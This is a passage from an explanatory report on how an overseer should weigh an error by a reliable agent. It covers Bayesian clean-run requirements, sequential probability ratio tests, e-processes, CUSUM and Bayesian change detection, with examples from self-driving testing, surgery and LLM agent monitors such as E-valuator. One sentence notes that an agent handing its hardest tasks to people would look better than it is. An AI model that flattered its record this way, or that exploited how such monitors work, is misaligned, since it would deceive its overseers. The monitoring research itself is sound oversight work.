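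A single fatality removes most of this advantage. If it happened just after the 69 million clean miles, the vehicle would need about 1.49 billion more miles without a fatality to restore 95% confidence by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The total would be 1.56 billion miles, compared with about 435 million under a uniform prior. Much of the difference comes from their floor of one fatality in 10^15 miles. With a floor of one in 10^12, the total would be about 920 million.

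The example with 43 fatalities is harder to accept as a practical standard. To show that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, the worst-case method requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. By then the observed rate would be one fatality per 1.8 billion miles, 16 times better than the claim. The worst-case prior still puts 90% of its weight on a rate that is absurd given 43 fatalities. An assessor with that much data should be able to justify a more detailed prior and get a more sensible answer.

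For extremely long clean records, the run needed to offset one fatality levels off at about 9.2 billion miles, the average distance between fatalities for a vehicle that exactly meets the target of being 100 times safer. The beta-prior calculations follow the same pattern, with recovery taking about one over the estimated error rate.

Disengagements, when control passes from an autonomous vehicle to its human driver, are more frequent than fatalities, which are very rare. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Its best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but they do not establish safety, because some disengagements are unnecessary and drivers miss some dangerous situations. As the vehicle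 improves, drivers may also trust it more and fail more often to intervene when they should.

### Reusing a record after a change

Vehicle software also changes during testing. Even if the software is generally improving, the latest update may have made it worse, and a model fitted to the trend would not reveal this until the next failure. However, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that repeating full-scale road testing before every periodic update would probably be unaffordable.

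Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper offers a middle way, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version passed by driving 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch.

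The assessor starts from different beliefs in the two cases, which resolves the apparent paradox in that last result. They had direct grounds for 90% confidence that the old version met the safety target, but they believe only that the new version is probably no worse. If the same direct grounds apply to the new version, the assessor should include them.

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point, because more miles with it cannot rule out the worst remaining explanation, which is that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it unacceptable.

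Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a vehicle that stays the same while its driving conditions change from winter to summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and also starts with some confidence in the vehicle's safety in each season. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones. They leave software updates to future work, so an overseer can't use the 120 figure to shorten the clean run required of a repaired agent.

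### When no clean run is long enough

In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad recalculate Littlewood and Wright's second rule, keeping only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 100,000, and above one in 100,000. This raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 40,440 with no failures, and from 9,229 to 62,567 with one. With some other partial beliefs, no clean run is long enough to make up for one failure.

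If the middle range extended up to 1 in 1,000 instead, no clean run would be long enough after a failure. The failure rules out perfect software, and in the worst case, even after an unlimited clean run, the assessor could conclude only that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the top of the middle range. Software with that failure rate has a 95.5% chance of handling the next 46 demands, which is below the required 99%. Salako and Muhammad say that to avoid such results, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

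A similar problem arises in the 2026 paper when failures come in different types. A vehicle's safety monitor, for example, can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Suppose the assessor knows that no monitor is perfect but allows that a good one might never raise false alarms. The first false alarm then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later clean run restores it. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, the required run is finite, but it can still be about 1,000 times as long as it would be if they ignored the types.

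Ignoring the types can make the result too optimistic, even though it may seem cautious. Popov had found a similar effect for assessments that ignore operating conditions. In either case, an infinite requirement means that the overseer's stated beliefs are too weak for a clean run alone to be enough, not that the agent is hopeless. The overseer needs some other kind of evidence.

Doubts about independence can have a similar effect even when the record has no failures. In the 2026 paper's example without failures, an assessor who is not certain that outcomes are independent becomes more confident at first as the clean run grows, but eventually becomes less confident. A very long clean run may mean only that conditions have stayed easy, in which case an unreliable system could produce one too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the worst-case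 method to tests whose outcomes may be related, including records with failures.

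## Testing whether the agent meets its standard

It takes thousands of error-free tasks to establish with 99% confidence that an agent errs less than once in 1,000 tasks, mostly because an agent slightly worse than the standard is hard to distinguish from one that meets it. An overseer who is mainly worried about a degraded agent that fails 1 task in 20 can get an answer much sooner. The usual method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control during the Second World War.

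### How the test works

In a conventional test, the overseer decides in advance how many tasks to check and reaches a verdict at the end. In Wald's test, the overseer looks at the record after every task, then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or waits for one more observation (Lauritzen, *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, 2004).

The overseer compares two hypotheses, that the agent's error rate is 0.001 and that it is 0.05. They keep a running sum that starts at zero, and after each task they add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

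- an error adds ln(0.05/0.001) = 3.91;
- a success adds ln(0.95/0.999) = −0.050.

It therefore takes about 78 successes to offset one error. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole record for a degraded agent divided by its probability for an acceptable one, so a Bayesian overseer would add it to their log odds that the agent is degraded.

The overseer rejects the agent if the sum reaches an upper boundary and accepts it if the sum reaches a lower one. Two error probabilities set the boundaries. Let α be the chance of rejecting an agent at the standard, and β the chance of accepting a degraded one. Wald's boundaries are

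ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α))

With both probabilities at 5%, these are +2.94 and −2.94, where the record is 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

A new agent that makes no errors reaches the lower boundary after 59 tasks. If a new agent makes an error in its first 20 tasks, the sum passes the upper boundary and the overseer rejects the agent. If the first error comes between tasks 21 and 59, the test continues. For example, an agent that fails on task 59, one success short of acceptance, has a sum of 1.00. It then needs 79 more tasks without an error to pass, and the overseer would reject it if it made a second error within the next 40.

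The overseer accepts a degraded agent 5.0% of the time, which matches the 5% target, but rejects an agent at the standard only 2.2% of the time. The second rate is below its 5% target because an error by the agent usually carries the sum well beyond the upper boundary, and Wald's formulas ignore the excess. A simpler rule, accepting after 59 tasks without an error and rejecting at the first error, would catch degraded agents about as often but would reject 5.7% of agents at the standard.

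Passing the test does not show that the agent meets the standard, because the test only compares two error rates and the agent's true rate may lie between them.

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 500 | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 50 | 36% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% |

An agent with ten times the permitted error rate passes two times out of three. An overseer who wants to detect smaller excesses can test 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 500 instead. An error then adds only 0.69, a success subtracts 0.001, and a new agent needs 2,941 clean tasks to pass. The agent in the running example would stand at −1.00 after 999 clean tasks and at −0.31 after its error, so the overseer would keep testing.

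### Credit from a long record

With the original hypotheses, the agent passed at task 59, so the test ended 941 tasks before the error. If an overseer kept the sum running anyway, it would be −50.2 after 999 clean tasks and −46.3 after the error. For the sum to reach the upper boundary, the agent would have to fail 14 tasks in a row, starting with task 1,000.

Since a degraded agent still gets most tasks right, the real delay would be much longer than 14 tasks. If the agent began failing 1 task in 20 after task 999, it would complete about 370 more tasks on average, with 18 or 19 errors, before the sum signalled. An agent degraded from the start would get a verdict after about 25 tasks on average.

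The delay is so long because both hypotheses assume the agent's error rate has been constant since its first task, so old successes offset the evidence of any recent deterioration.

Surgical monitoring has the same problem. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) warn that on a popular chart, which keeps a running total of expected minus observed deaths, a surgeon can build up credit and be far from the alarm limit when their performance changes. In one simulated scenario, a surgeon with an expected death rate of 10% loses all six patients from 94 to 99. At patient 100, the running-total chart was over its limit in 32% of runs. A CUSUM chart, which uses likelihood-ratio scores like Wald's but keeps the sum from falling below zero, was over its limit in all of them.

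If the overseer restarts the test after an error, the result depends on where they start. If they start with the error itself, the sum jumps to 3.91 and they reject the agent at once. An overseer who did this after every error would reject every agent that ever made one, so the test would no longer limit wrong rejections to 5%. They could fairly start with task 1,001 and leave the error out. The agent would then pass after 59 clean tasks, compared with the 5,635 it needed for 99% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Passing would make it unlikely that the agent is degraded, but wouldn't show that it meets the standard.

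Alternatively, the overseer could have run one test after another from the beginning. The 17th test would have started at task 945, and the error on task 1,000 would have left its sum at 1.15. A second error within the next 43 tasks would lead to rejection, while 82 tasks without an error would lead to acceptance. This response is sensible, but it depends on where in the test the error fell. If it had come on one of the first 20 tasks of a test, the overseer would have rejected the agent immediately. Each test also adds to the risk of a wrong rejection, which would be about 30% over the first 1,000 tasks for an agent exactly at the standard.

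### Stopping at any time

An overseer who checks the record after every task has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose that after each task they calculate the probability that an agent exactly at the standard would make at least this many errors, and raise an alarm if it is below 5%. Such an agent would set off the alarm within 1,000 tasks about 11% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of checks.

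The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, which is easiest to see by treating it as a bet. The overseer stakes 1 unit against the hypothesis that the agent is at the standard. Each error multiplies the stake by 50 and each success multiplies it by 0.951. If the agent's error rate is exactly 0.001, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 0.951 = 1

so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with 1 unit, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, however long they play. This is Ville's inequality, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

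An e-process is a running score that is never negative and, if the hypothesis under test is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the overseer chooses to stop. If the overseer raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if they check the score as often as they like and stop because the budget ran out or the results look bad. On a natural-log scale this threshold is 3.00, slightly above Wald's 2.94.

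The guarantee also holds when tasks are not independent, as long as the chance of an error on the next task, given everything that has happened so far, is never above 0.001. Under that condition, the bet remains fair or unfavourable to the overseer.

The overseer also needs the test to detect a degraded agent, and a limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that. A score that stayed at 1 forever would be a valid e-process but would never detect anything. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) separates the validity of a threshold from its efficiency. For the likelihood ratio, the average time to detection is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average amount that each task of a degraded agent adds to the sum. In the example, that is 3.00/0.148, or about 20 tasks, and somewhat under 30 once the overshoot is included.

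Polson and colleagues also derive the best threshold from the overseer's prior odds and how harmful each of the two mistakes is. If the overseer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the agent is acceptable, and missing a degraded agent is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 99/10, or 9.9, instead of 20.

Using Ville's inequality does not remove stored credit. After 999 clean tasks, the overseer's stake has shrunk to about 10^−22 and would need the same 14 errors in a row to recover. Zhou and colleagues offer a variant for failures that emerge late, in which the overseer divides the stake among many possible starting points. If the overseer divided it equally among the first 2,000 tasks, an error at task 1,000 would bring the total to only 0.5, but a second error at task 1,001 would bring it to about 25, enough for an alarm.

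Zhou and colleagues designed their method for auditors who use earlier results to choose each test case, much as an overseer might respond to an error by checking similar tasks. They applied it to an AI system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor had to find out whether agreement fell below 83% in any sizeable group of cases. An auditor that learned where the system was weak detected the problem more often than one that sampled every category evenly. In some of their experiments, 20 cases were enough. The auditor that sampled evenly often passed flawed systems, so an overseer who finds nothing wrong after an error has learned little unless they tested the kinds of task where the agent is likely to be weak.

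### Testing an AI agent during a task

Other researchers have used e-processes to judge a single task while the agent is still working on it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that the task will end in a correct answer, using scores from a verifier, a model that rates each step the agent takes. After each step, it divides the probability of the scores so far in a failing task by their probability in a successful one, and it stops the task if this ratio crosses a threshold.

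Nobody knows the true probabilities of the scores, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred past tasks with known outcomes. The estimate is imperfect, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the threshold of 1/α. They therefore take a separate calibration set of successful tasks, record the highest ratio each one reached, and set the threshold high enough that only a fraction α of successful tasks should cross it. This guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration tasks.

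They tested the method with three agents on six mathematics and question-answering datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, when the user allows false alarms on up to 40% of successful tasks.

| Method | Successful tasks stopped | Failing tasks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
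| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator gave up 6 percentage points of detection power to stay within the limit, compared with 48 for the calibrated threshold on the raw score. Stopping early also saved computation. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

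These error rates would be unworkable for an agent as reliable as the one in the example. If it failed 1 task in 1,000 and the HotpotQA rates carried over, the overseer would stop about 400 good tasks for every bad one they caught. A stricter limit needs more data. Given how Sadhuka and colleagues divide the permitted error, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful calibration tasks, and a 0.1% limit requires about 10,230.

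*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that E-valuator's sequential method may not be worth the added complexity. The paper compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold. The tests used mathematical problems, where the model's answer could be wrong, and conversations in which it could produce harmful content. On mathematics, the simpler monitor had about the same power as the calibrated E-valuator and flagged wrong answers earlier, about halfway through. On harmful content, E-valuator caught more on one dataset and the simpler monitor caught more on the other.

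Schirmer and colleagues also ran E-valuator with Ville's original threshold. It had the highest power on mathematics when they allowed few false alarms, but with Mistral-7B, one of the two models, its false-alarm rate exceeded the limit at both the 5% and 10% settings. This fits what Sadhuka and colleagues found with estimated ratios. An overseer who uses Ville's threshold with an estimated ratio should therefore check the false-alarm rate on real tasks.

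The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, power at a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

Both studies test one trajectory at a time, meaning the sequence of steps that makes up one task. This can help an overseer stop a bad task before it takes effect. But the studies do not combine results across tasks, so they do not show whether an agent with one error in 1,000 tasks still meets its standard.

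### Tests on doctors' records

Medicine has applied Wald's test to real track records. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, ran it retrospectively on three sets of patients to see when it could have raised an alarm:

- patients aged 65 and over of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them, from 1979 to 1997;
- babies under one year old who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995;
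- adults whom a team of surgeons in London had operated on for heart disease.

The outcomes were annual deaths for some of the data and deaths within 30 days for the rest. A doctor with sicker patients will lose more of them, so the test adjusts the score for each patient's risk. In Steiner and Woodall's formulas, if a patient's expected risk of death is p and the test is designed to detect R times the expected odds of death, a death adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) to the score and a survival adds ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)). With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, while the death of a patient with a 30% risk adds 0.43. An overseer could treat an agent's errors in the same way if they could estimate the difficulty of each task before seeing the result.

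With boundaries that Spiegelhalter and colleagues call reasonable, the test could have signalled a problem at Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman, it could have signalled in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with. The London surgeons' results did not deviate significantly from what was expected.

The 12-year range for Shipman shows how much the result depends on the expected death rate. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the earlier possible signal at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Even that was late, since a patient he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of the 215 victims the public inquiry confirmed. The early signal was also only theoretical, because nobody had the necessary data on family doctors' death rates at the time.

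False alarms become a bigger problem when an overseer monitors many people or agents at once. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so a test with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one would flag about 1,350 innocent doctors. A feasibility study for the inquiry monitored 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999, and required stronger evidence to account for this problem. The study flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. They recommend treating such alarms as a reason to investigate the cause carefully, not as an accusation.

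The test has performed better where the data on patients' risks were good. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts to find hospitals where the odds of death were at least twice the expected level. It set α at 5% and β at 10%, for which Wald's formulas give boundaries of 2.89 and −2.25. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alarms at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases at two hospitals.

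## Detecting whether the agent has become worse

When a reliable agent fails, the overseer may suspect that it was never as good as its record suggested, or that it was good but has recently become worse. A long clean record is strong evidence that the agent was not seriously unreliable from the start, but much weaker evidence that it has not changed recently.

The table compares two explanations of the running example's record of 999 correct tasks followed by an error. Either the agent got worse at some point and began failing 1 task in 20, or it stayed at the standard throughout. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours deterioration.

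| Degraded since task | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10^−20 |
| 801 | 0.002 |
| 901 | 0.3 |
| 951 | 4.3 |
| 991 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 50 |

Correct results from before the supposed change are equally probable under both explanations, so they cancel out. Only correct results since the change are evidence against it, and 78 of them are needed to outweigh the error. A clean run of 999 tasks is therefore hardly better evidence against a recent breakdown than a clean run of 100.

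### The CUSUM chart

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to detect changes in industrial production, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It uses the same scores as the sequential probability ratio test, so each error adds 3.91 and each success subtracts 0.050, but the sum cannot fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

The agent's earlier successes therefore do not offset a later error. Its sum is still zero after 999 clean tasks, and the error raises it to 3.91, as an error on the first task would have. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the CUSUM in effect considers every possible starting point for the change and keeps the one that best fits the results. In the table above, that starting point is task 1,000, which has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the logarithm of 50 is 3.91.

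The overseer signals a deterioration when the sum reaches a threshold. The sum will eventually reach it even if the agent stays at the standard. Statisticians therefore choose the threshold based on the average number of tasks between false alarms and the average detection delay, rather than limiting the lifetime chance of a false alarm to, say, 5%.

With a threshold of 3.5, every error triggers a signal. An agent at the standard makes an error about once every 1,000 tasks, so false alarms are also about 1,000 tasks apart on average. A degraded agent fails 1 task in 20, so detecting it takes 20 tasks on average. This rule uses only the latest result, which makes it a version of the older Shewhart chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) reports that Shewhart's rule gives the best chance of catching a change on the very task where it happens, though here that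 chance is only 5%.

With a threshold of 5, one error does not trigger a signal. The sum falls back towards zero as the agent gets tasks right, so a second error triggers a signal only if it comes within the next 57 tasks. An agent at the standard has a 5.5% chance of making another error that soon, so false alarms occur about once every 19,000 tasks. A degraded agent has a 95% chance, and the chart takes 41 tasks on average to detect the change. In effect, the chart measures the gaps between errors. Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) noted this equivalence for pass/fail data and found that charting each item separately detects changes much faster than grouping items into batches.

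The degraded agent's error rate of 1 in 20 is an assumption, so the next table shows the average number of tasks before a signal at other rates.

| True error rate | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 330 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 41 |

### Reacting to the first error or the second

Waiting for a second error makes false alarms 19 times rarer but delays detection by another 21 tasks. A degraded agent makes about one error in 21 tasks, so waiting allows roughly one more error for each real deterioration.

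Suppose real deteriorations happen about once in 10,000 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, an overseer who reacts to every error prevents about one further error but has nine or ten more false alarms. Reacting to the first error is then worthwhile if another error would do more harm than nine or ten unnecessary investigations. If deteriorations happen once in 1,000 tasks, it is worthwhile if another error would do more harm than about one unnecessary investigation.

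These delays count only tasks whose outcomes the overseer checks. If the overseer checks 1 task in 10, a delay of 41 checked tasks means the agent completes about 410 tasks and makes about 20 errors before the signal. So even an overseer who decides to wait for a second error has good reason to check all of the next 57 tasks.

With these scores, an overseer cannot set a threshold that gives a false alarm rate between those of the two rules, such as one per 5,000 tasks. Any threshold up to 3.91 gives one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, and a threshold slightly above that gives one per 14,300. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes this as a general problem with pass/fail data, which arises because the sum moves in jumps.

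Calculating or simulating the false-alarm rate is better than relying on the general formula. Halme and Koivunen's formula guarantees that the average time before a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the threshold. For a threshold of 5, that minimum is only 148 tasks, but the true average is about 19,000. An overseer who used the formula to guarantee an average of 19,000 tasks would set the threshold at 9.85 and need at least three errors for a signal.

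Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change than CUSUM, assuming the overseer knows the error rates before and after the change. Minimising the worst case is reasonable because, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no rule has the shortest delay for every possible time of change.

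### The probability that the agent has deteriorated

A CUSUM signal does not give the probability that the agent has become worse, because that also depends on how common deteriorations are. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, developed a Bayesian method that includes this information. He showed that to minimise the average delay in detecting a change, for a given probability of false alarm, the overseer should track the posterior probability that the change has already happened.

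The usual version gives each task the same small chance, ρ, of being the point of change. If p is the current probability that the agent has deteriorated, the overseer makes two adjustments for each task:

- before the task, they raise the probability to p + (1 − p) × ρ, to allow for a change at that moment;
- after the task, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 50 for an error and 0.951 for a success.

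If ρ is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the agent has deteriorated levels off at about 2% during a clean run, because at that level each success lowers it by as much as the chance of a new change raises it. The error on the 1,000th task then raises the probability to 51%.

If the following tasks go well, the probability falls to 29% after 20 tasks, 10% after 50, and below 3% after about 90. A second error after 20 clean tasks would instead raise it to 95%.

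In the fixed-rate model, the error only doubled the estimated chance of failure on the next task, and undoing the increase took 1,000 clean tasks. If the overseer allows for the possibility that the agent has changed, the same error raises that chance from 0.2% to 2.6%, but about 90 clean tasks remove most of the increase, because a badly degraded agent would probably have failed again by then.

The result depends heavily on ρ, as the table shows.

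| Chance of change at each task | Probability of deterioration before the error | After the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 9.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The CUSUM value after the error is 3.91 in every row. An overseer who treats it as proof of deterioration would usually be right if agents break down once every 100 tasks, but would be wrong 99% of the time if they break down once every 100,000.

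An agent's own record is little help in estimating ρ if the agent has never visibly deteriorated. The overseer can get a better estimate from comparable agents by dividing their total number of deteriorations by the total number of tasks they performed. Treating ρ as constant is a simplification, because deterioration is more likely at some moments, such as when a new model version arrives.

The overseer signals once the probability that the agent has become worse reaches a chosen level. If that level is 95%, no more than 5% of signals will be false, provided that ρ and the two error rates are right. In the example, reaching 95% requires a second error within 22 tasks of the first. The first error alone is just enough to reach 50%.

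Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation with continuous measurements, with each method set to give a false alarm every 1,000 observations on average. CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the very start, which was the hardest case for every method. Shiryaev's Bayesian method was faster when the change came later. This favours Shiryaev's method for an agent with a long record, although an overseer with no idea of ρ may still prefer CUSUM.

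### Discounting old evidence

A simpler approach is to keep estimating one error rate but give old results less weight. Online reputation systems, which rate buyers and sellers from past transactions, have used this method for decades. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses the same beta distribution as the estimates earlier in this report, with a uniform prior. It adds a forgetting factor, λ, from 0 to 1, because people may change their behaviour. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the existing counts of successes and failures by λ. A λ of 1 gives all results equal weight, and a λ of 0 counts only the latest result.

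Jøsang and Ismail also give an example of why a good record may not protect against a change in behaviour. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Giving less weight to old sales would not necessarily have helped, because recent honest sales are just as easy to exploit.

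Discounting makes the estimate much more responsive when an agent's reliability really changes. Suppose the agent in the example starts failing 1 task in 20 after its 999 clean tasks, and makes five errors in the next 100. The estimated error rate is only 0.5% without discounting, but about 4% with λ = 0.99, which is close to the true rate of 5%.

Discounting older results, however, prevents the overseer from recognising a very reliable agent. A forgetting factor of λ gives the estimate an effective memory of about 1/(1 − λ) tasks, or 100 tasks if λ = 0.99. The estimated error rate then never falls below about 1/102, or 1%, however long the agent goes without an error. This is ten times the permitted rate. Raising λ to 0.999 extends the memory to 1,000 tasks and allows the estimate to approach 0.1%, but the estimate then rises slowly if the agent becomes worse.

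Discounting is also a less efficient way to detect a change. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) compared CUSUM with an exponentially weighted moving average, which discounts old results in the same way. They used a weight equivalent to λ = 0.99 and set both charts to give a false alarm roughly every 14,000 to 15,000 patients. When a complication rate rose from 1% to 2%, CUSUM took an average of 750 patients to signal and the moving average took 990. When it rose to 3% instead, the averages were almost equal, at 320 and 350.

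The moving average estimates the current error rate, which makes it easier to interpret than a CUSUM score. But one forgetting factor cannot suit both purposes here, because confirming a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires a memory of thousands of tasks and catching a breakdown requires a short one. An overseer can avoid this conflict by estimating the error rate from the full record and running a CUSUM alongside it. Reputation researchers seem not to have taken up this option. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), nobody had previously applied pass/fail CUSUM to fraudulent ratings, because research on quality control and trust had developed separately.

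### Monitoring individual surgeons

Surgeons began to apply CUSUM to their own results in the 1990s. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998) cites de Leval and colleagues, who analysed an unacceptable number of deaths among newborns after heart surgery and concluded that a CUSUM would have revealed the problem earlier.

A plain CUSUM can mislead if some surgeons take harder cases. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000), Steiner, Cook and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores for each patient's risk, as in the test on the Shipman and Bristol records. Their data covered 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, where 461 patients died within 30 days. They used the first two years of results to estimate risks of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They set the threshold at 4.5, which gives one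 false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or every nine years at that centre.

The centre's trainee surgeons show why the adjustment matters. They operated on relatively straightforward cases, and if an operation ran into serious difficulty, an experienced surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, so the trainees looked much better than their colleagues on an unadjusted CUSUM. An AI agent that hands its hardest tasks to a person would also look better than it is.

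Risk adjustment depends on an accurate model of risk. In simulations by Li, Jiang and colleagues (*Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, 2018), a chart with an oversimplified risk model took an average of 177 patients to detect a doubling in the odds of death, while one with a more flexible model took 123. The two did about equally well when the simple model was correct.

The choice of what to adjust for can even reverse a chart's result. Duclos, Carty and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, studied thyroid operations, which can injure the nerve that controls the vocal cords. For young surgeons, the expected rate of this injury fell from 15.7% to 3.3% over the first eight years of practice. For one surgeon in his second year, a chart that adjusted only for his patients signalled a warning after 11 operations.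 When the chart also adjusted for his experience, it instead signalled better results than expected, after 89 operations. For a surgeon with eight years' experience, the same adjustment changed the result from good to bad.

Duclos and colleagues consider the chart that doesn't adjust for experience misleading, which is fair if the aim is to judge how well a surgeon is progressing. But a beginner's patient faces the beginner's actual risk, even if that risk is normal for beginners. An adjusted chart shows whether a surgeon is doing worse than expected for their experience, but not whether their error rate is acceptable.

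Surgeons and statisticians have also disagreed about whether CUSUM is worth its complexity. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate: should we use variable adjusted life displays*, argued for a simpler chart, the running total of expected minus observed deaths, which surgeons can construct and read without specialist training. They acknowledged its stored-credit problem but said surgeons should not have to wait for statistical significance before reflecting on an apparent trend, because waiting could lead to more deaths and damage a career that some retraining might have saved.

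Steiner and Woodall replied with simulations in which CUSUM did better in most comparisons, not only in the one that involved stored credit. When 2% of a surgeon's patients died instead of the expected 1%, CUSUM was over its limit at patient 200 in 32% of runs, and the simpler chart in 21%. The simpler chart was ahead at patient 25, by 8% to 1%. Neither chart detected small changes well. When the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients, CUSUM was over its limit 100 patients later in only 12% of runs.

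In practice the two sides differ little. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the simpler chart while a CUSUM runs in the background to generate the signals. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a single display and tries it on past results from 45 surgeons in Lyon. When the CUSUM signals, the display highlights every operation since the sum was last at zero. That point is a rough estimate of when the deterioration began, so an overseer could use it to decide which of an agent's earlier tasks to re-examine.

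Slow outcomes also make it harder to detect that an agent has become worse. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) found that a pass/fail CUSUM for hospitals signalled about a year later than charts that tracked failures in continuous time. Detection delays measured in tasks can therefore understate the real delay if some errors are discovered only months later.

### Monitoring AI systems

Researchers have started to apply the same methods to AI. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect failures in agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method raises an alarm when evidence of surprising behaviour accumulates across several measurements, without needing another model to judge each step. It needs recalibrating for every deployment, much as a surgical chart needs a risk model that fits the hospital's own patients.

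*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when monitoring detects a change, the overseer may need to suspend guarantees based on earlier data and establish them again under the new conditions. If the overseer confirmed that the agent in the example had become worse, its 999 correct results would no longer count as evidence that it meets the standard.

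## What the error itself reveals

The calculations so far treat every error alike, but the overseer can see which task the agent failed and what it did, and can often find out whether it would fail again. These details can matter more than the number of errors because they show whether the simple model's assumptions hold.

### Easy and hard tasks

An agent can be very reliable at routine work and poor at unusual work. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, therefore gives a vehicle a separate accident rate for each operating condition, such as motorway driving in sunshine or city driving in snow. The overall rate is

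w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + ...

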